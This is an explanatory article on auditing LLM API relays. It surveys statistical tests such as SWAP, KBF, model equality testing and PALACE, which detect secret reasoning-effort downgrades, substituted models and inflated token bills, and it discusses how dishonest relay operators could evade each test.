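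A relay can also keep the right model but change its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The price per token is the same at every effort, but a high setting often produces several times as many tokens. According to *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a relay that charges a monthly fee or a fixed price per request saves money by lowering the effort, while one that adds a markup to every token earns more by raising it. One relay that appeared to raise the effort charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another relay did.

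Some relays state in their documentation that they treat the two highest settings as "high". But if a relay changes the setting secretly, a customer can't count on the model's developer to reveal it. When Zhang and colleagues altered the effort setting in requests to four major providers, all four processed the requests normally and gave no sign of which effort setting they had used.

### Clocks and meters in the relay's hands

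Lowering the effort makes replies faster, but the relay can hide this by waiting before it passes them on. Zhang and colleagues built their own relay to test this. Gemini 3 Flash took 34.1 seconds at the effort the customer had paid for and 7.6 seconds when the relay secretly lowered it. With an artificial delay, the downgraded replies took 31.6 seconds, so an auditor timing them would not have noticed the change.

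A relay can add time to a reply but can't remove it. A reply that arrives much sooner than the advertised model could have written it is therefore still suspicious, but a normal speed is no longer reassuring, because the relay may have delayed a faster model's output. Streaming doesn't help much, because the relay can also hold back individual tokens. Nor do the traffic patterns that can identify a model behind encryption, because the relay repackages everything it forwards.

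*Real Money, Fake Models* suggests treating a service as suspect if the standard deviation of its response times exceeds 15% of their average, since switching between models would make the times erratic. Queues also make them erratic, so a legitimate service that averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of half a second would fail this check. A dishonest provider could pass it by delaying replies so that they all take the same total time.

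Token counts are even easier to falsify, because the relay only has to write down a different number. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to the official services and to 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For one question, OpenAI reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Altogether, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens for the same requests. A relay may have added a long block of hidden instructions to each request or altered the count, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Replies from the relay with the largest surplus suggested that it wraps each request in a coding assistant's instructions, which would account for the extra tokens.

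Wu and colleagues could compare the bill with the account balance at six relays. The charges matched the reported usage to the cent, including the surplus at the one relay that was in both groups. A matching bill therefore shows only that the relay correctly calculated the charge from the usage it reported.

Tool records have the same weakness. They are close to ground truth about tool use on a direct connection to the developer, but someone else can edit them when they pass through a relay. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, and a fifth returned two web-search calls even though the request had offered no tools. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relay, the model or a conversion between formats had produced these records, or whether any search had taken place.

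The remaining evidence is the answers. A relay can edit those too, but it can't correct a wrong answer to a hard new problem without solving the problem.

### The same problem at two efforts

An auditor could compare a relay's accuracy with that of the official service, as Wu and colleagues did. They flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the other ten. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But low accuracy could come from a different model, a lower effort setting or added instructions. The comparison also requires an account with the developer, which some relay customers can't get.

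Zhang and colleagues compare the relay with itself instead of with the official service. Their method, SWAP, starts with a type of problem that the model usually solves at the effort level the customer pays for but often gets wrong at a lower one. For several models they used Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing stones from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The model has to find a winning first move. With heaps of 8, 21, 33 and 61, for example, taking one stone from the largest heap wins. Finding this move requires a binary calculation that models tend to get wrong at low effort.

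The auditor generates a new problem and sends it to the relay twice, once at the paid effort and once at the lower one, which serves as a control. A coin toss decides which request goes first, and each carries a random label so that the relay can't reuse a stored reply. A program scores both answers. The pair counts as a win if the paid answer scores higher and a loss if it scores lower, and ties are ignored.

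The null hypothesis is that the relay treats both requests alike. If it has lowered the paid request to the control effort, switched off reasoning for both or sent both to a weaker model, the two answers come from the same process, and either is equally likely to be the better one. The chance that the paid request's answer wins seven times in a row is then 1 in 128. SWAP therefore assumes that the customer isn't getting the effort they paid for until the answers show a difference, whereas most statistical tests assume that the company is honest until the data contradict it.

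Both requests go out at nearly the same time, so changes in the model or its servers from one week to the next affect both. Certification doesn't use a record of the official service's past behavior, which could go out of date.

### Betting on the better answer

SWAP uses a betting score that lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score is much like the one Turk and Polson proposed for chess.

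SWAP's test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and, before each pair, bets a fraction f of it on the paid answer being better. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. If the relay treats both requests alike, the game is fair because the two multipliers average 1. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. SWAP therefore certifies the relay when the money reaches 20, so a relay that ignores the setting has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

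The best stake depends on how large the difference between the two efforts is, which the auditor doesn't know. Staking everything doubles the money with each win but loses it all at the first loss, and a tiny stake hardly grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the first unit evenly among all stakes from 0 to 1 and add up the results. With s wins among d untied pairs, the evidence value is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s × (1 − f)^(d − s) df

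For s straight wins, this comes to (2^(s+1) − 1)/(s + 1). Six wins give 127/7 ≈ 18.1, just short of the threshold, and seven give 255/8 ≈ 31.9. The fastest possible certification therefore takes seven pairs, or 14 requests, which matches the minimum in the paper's summary. Yet the paper's tables list several certifications of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, after six pairs. The stated rule can't produce those, so either the audits used a different weighting or the count is wrong.

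Losses are expensive:

| Losses so far | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 |

The number of pairs an honest service needs depends mainly on the difference between the two efforts. If ρ is the share of pairs without a tie and θ is the share of those that the paid answer wins, the expected number is roughly

N ≈ ln 20 / (ρ × [θ ln 2θ + (1 − θ) ln 2(1 − θ)])

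Suppose the paid effort solves 95% of the problems, the control solves 50%, and their results are independent. Then ρ is 0.5, θ is 0.95, and the audit needs about 12 pairs. If the control solves 80% instead, the audit needs about 56 pairs. The auditor gives up after three times the expected number of pairs or after 20 pairs, whichever is more.

### Twenty models out of 27

Zhang and colleagues tried SWAP on 27 models from 11 developers and found suitable problems for 20. A certification cost from a tenth of a cent for Tencent's Hy4 Flash to $3.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, and at most 20 cents for 13 of the models.

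Several of the seven other models are among the strongest. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra still solved the hardest level of every type of problem. On some even harder counting problems, it got two-thirds right at both efforts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same result at both efforts in 29 of 30 pairs. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons for as long as a problem requires even at low effort, and correctly added up the digits of a 3,840-digit number. The researchers found one problem that separated its two efforts, but an audit using it would have cost more than $10. They argue that customers lose little from a downgrade if low effort does as well. That is reasonable for problems with one right answer, but people may buy high effort for writing or open-ended analysis, which a program can't easily score.

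The researchers had ground truth for every request on the relay they built. They certified all the honest services and 3.7% of the downgraded ones, within the 5% limit. They certified none of the downgraded services that also faked their response times. SWAP never uses response times, so faking them should make no difference, and the gap between 3.7% and zero is probably due to chance.

The researchers then audited seven commercial relays, which they call A to G. They ran 89 audits of different models and certified 69. Relay A passed all 20 of its audits, and each of the other six failed at least one.

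### What a failed audit leaves open

When an audit fails, SWAP also labels the likely cause. The auditor averages all the scores and compares the result with the midpoint between the two efforts' scores on a connection known to be honest. A lower average counts as a downgrade, and a higher one as an upgrade, in which the relay ran the low-effort request at a higher effort. Of the 20 failures, 9 were downgrades and 11 upgrades. These five show how much the evidence varies:

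| Model and relay | Relay: paid / control score | Honest connection: paid / control score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, C | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.10 | Downgrade |
| Hy4, B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | Upgrade |
| Gemini 3 Flash, B | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.78 | Upgrade |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, F | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.67 | Downgrade |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, B | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.67 | Upgrade |

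The first two are hard to explain innocently. Relay C's version of Gemini 4 Argon did worse at the effort level customers paid for than the real model does at low effort, so the relay probably switched off reasoning or served a weaker model. Relay B's version of Hy4 solved every problem with reasoning supposedly off, although the real model solved none with reasoning off.

The two results for GPT-6.1 Sol are nearly identical, but they received opposite labels because their averages fell on either side of the midpoint, 0.81. Both also look much like the result for the honest connection. Failing to reach 20 units shows only that the paid answers didn't win often enough within the allotted pairs, which can happen to an honest service by chance.

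The model can also change. On the honest connection, Zhang and colleagues needed 26 pairs to certify Claude Sonnet 5 on one date and 104 on another. An auditor who had set a limit of 78 pairs, three times the first count, would have failed an honest service on the second date.

Gemini 3 Flash on relay B is harder to explain. Its two scores were almost equal, but the paid requests took 39.1 seconds and the controls 12.9, so the relay seems to have treated them differently. When the researchers ran eight extra pairs with an even lower effort as the control, all the control answers were wrong, as on the honest connection. The relay therefore passes on at least some effort settings. The researchers suggest that the relay raised "low" to an intermediate level, or that the model had changed. The second explanation is plausible because the model's low-effort score on the honest connection had reached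 0.87 on one date.

A certificate shows only that the paid request got better treatment than the low-effort control. A relay could lower "max" to "medium" and still pass if medium beat low. It could also pass by making the control worse, for instance by running the paid request at low effort and the low-effort request with no reasoning. Using the next effort down as the control makes it harder to lower the paid effort undetected, but it may also shrink the paid answer's advantage over a fair coin, and halving that advantage roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. A relay could also watch for the same problem arriving at two effort levels, treat those requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

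### Identifying a model by its stable mistakes

A certificate also doesn't establish which model answered, since many models do better with more reasoning. To identify the model, Fang and colleagues use facts so obscure that models disagree about them, a method they call "knowledge boundary as fingerprint" (KBF).

The useful questions for identifying a model are those it answers the same way each time but other models often answer differently. Every strong model gives the correct boiling point of water, so asking for it doesn't distinguish between them. On very obscure questions, even a single model changes its answer from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for some solvent is easier to recognise than one that gives the right one, much as a pupil's systematic subtraction error reveals more about their method than a correct answer does.

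The auditor first asks the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks it about each one several times with different wording or settings and keeps those it answers consistently. The auditor often also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. In tests with four models, each repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

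Next, the auditor measures how often the official model contradicts its own stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions, or about three. Because that count is so small, KBF uses an upper confidence limit on the rate, here about 4.4%. Even at that rate, an honest relay would differ from the stored answers on only about ten questions on average. One relay differed on 13.4%, or about 30, and another on 43.8%. If the questions are independent, an honest relay would differ on 30 or more by chance in fewer than one in a million audits.

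Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. In 155 pairings, the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class, and KBF detected all 155. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself, or in 28 later ones, 13 of which used newly released models. With only 44 such tests, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. The method also worked when the researchers gave the model a role, such as customer support, or added retrieved documents to the prompt.

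A relay that swaps models for only some requests is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the researchers could detect a cheap substitute 95% of the time once it handled 15% to 34% of the requests, depending on the models. A substitute of the same class had to handle 22% to 55% of the requests to be detected as often.

KBF flagged seven of the 28 models offered by six commercial relays, and six of the seven were versions of Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 7% would produce about two flags among 28 honest services, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. Seven relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version at five of them but the more expensive version at only one. A flag shows only that the answers differ from the official model's, and the researchers say that finding the cause would take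 further evidence.

### Comparing whole distributions of replies

Other identity tests compare the full range of replies to a prompt. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) had models continue passages from Wikipedia and measured how often two replies had the same character in the same position. If replies from the relay resemble one another more than they resemble replies from the genuine model, the two sources probably differ. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

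Such a test also detects harmless differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged one service because every reply lacked a space at the beginning. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions and settings, it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 tests of a genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues score each reply by how predictable its words are under the genuine model, then rank it among 100 replies they generate with that model. If the relay serves the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs only one reply per prompt from the relay, and the prompts can be ordinary questions that don't look like a test. But the auditor has to run the genuine model locally, which is possible only for open models. The test also largely failed to detect models whose numbers had been rounded to eight bits, a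 common way to cut costs.

The cheapest approach, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is to repeatedly ask a model to make an arbitrary choice, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often. The researchers estimated that a test with five such questions and 250 requests would cost less than five cents on each of the four models they priced. The test reliably detected full substitutions among 16 models, but for some models even a minor change to the settings triggered an alarm.

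Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that other models often identified themselves as LLaMA when instructed to be LLaMA. The researchers see more promise in token probabilities, or in secure hardware that certifies which program it runs, but both depend on the provider's cooperation.

### Checking the reasoning bill

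Even if the model and the effort are right, the bill may misstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes that the provider commit to a record of the reasoning without revealing it. The provider converts each token and each block of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines the lists into a code called a hash. Changing any token later would change the hash. The auditor asks for a few of the lists, checks that they fit the hash, and uses a small neural network to judge whether the blocks are relevant to the answer. In the researchers' own tests, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake.

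A relay usually couldn't take part in such an audit on its own, because the developer never sends it the hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* describes PALACE, a method that requires less from the provider. PALACE trains a language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the answer, using examples that the provider has to release. One version came within 33% of the true count on 88% of general questions but only 64% of mathematics problems. An auditor who questioned every count outside that range would therefore wrongly suspect 36% of honest counts in mathematics. Errors partly cancel over many questions, and that version's total for mathematics was off by less than 7%, so PALACE is better suited to checking a monthly bill than a single reply.

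Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a provider could overstate usage and still pass both kinds of audit, because the provider supplies the evidence.

| Method | What it checks | What the auditor needs | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | Whether paid effort beats a lower effort | Problems on which effort matters | Nothing beyond normal service |
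| KBF | Whether the model gives the same obscure answers | Access to the official model | Nothing beyond normal service |
| Model equality testing | Whether replies have the same distribution | Replies from the genuine model | Nothing beyond normal service |
| Rank-based test | Whether replies have the same distribution | A local copy of the model | Nothing beyond normal service |
| Arbitrary choices | Whether the model has the same favourites | Access to the official model | Nothing beyond normal service |
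| PALACE | Whether the token count is plausible | A trained predictor | Examples of its model's reasoning |
| CoIn | Whether the token count fits a committed record | A trusted third party to run the audit | A hash and samples for each audited reply |

### The right model with a different strategy

None of these methods identifies the strategy behind an answer. The same model can recall a fact, search for it or calculate it, and different models can send the same sum to the same calculator.

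A changed strategy can also look like a changed model. If a relay secretly adds web search, the model may stop making the mistakes that KBF uses to identify it, and the auditor would flag the service for being more accurate than expected. Fang and colleagues accept this result because the customer didn't order a service with added search. Miao and colleagues likewise say that their test can't show whether a difference comes from another model, document retrieval or tools.

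An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of treating a mix of models as a single model. One relay in the study by Wu and colleagues sometimes answered correctly when asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, and sometimes said it had not yet been awarded. The researchers point out that this pattern is consistent with part of the traffic reaching a model with older training data. An auditor who assumed there was only one model might instead conclude that it searches the web only some of the time.

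Hidden tools could mislead SWAP too. Some of its problems ask for the remainder when a large power is divided by another number, which a short program can compute almost instantly. If a relay gave a code tool only to the paid requests, they would keep winning, and SWAP would certify the relay for reasoning that never took place. If the relay gave the tool to both kinds of request, both answers would be right, and SWAP would report an upgrade although the model had reasoned no more than before.

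Different kinds of mistakes could help separate these cases. If a relay reproduces the official model's odd answers about boiling points but never makes mistakes on 100-digit sums, where the official model without tools does, it is probably serving the right model with a code tool or at a higher effort. If it gets the boiling points right but still makes the official model's usual mistakes on the sums, added search is a better explanation. Both inferences use only the answers, so the relay can't defeat them by adding a delay or changing a token count. To learn how reliable these inferences are, an auditor would have to build a relay with known tools, as Zhang and colleagues built one with known efforts.
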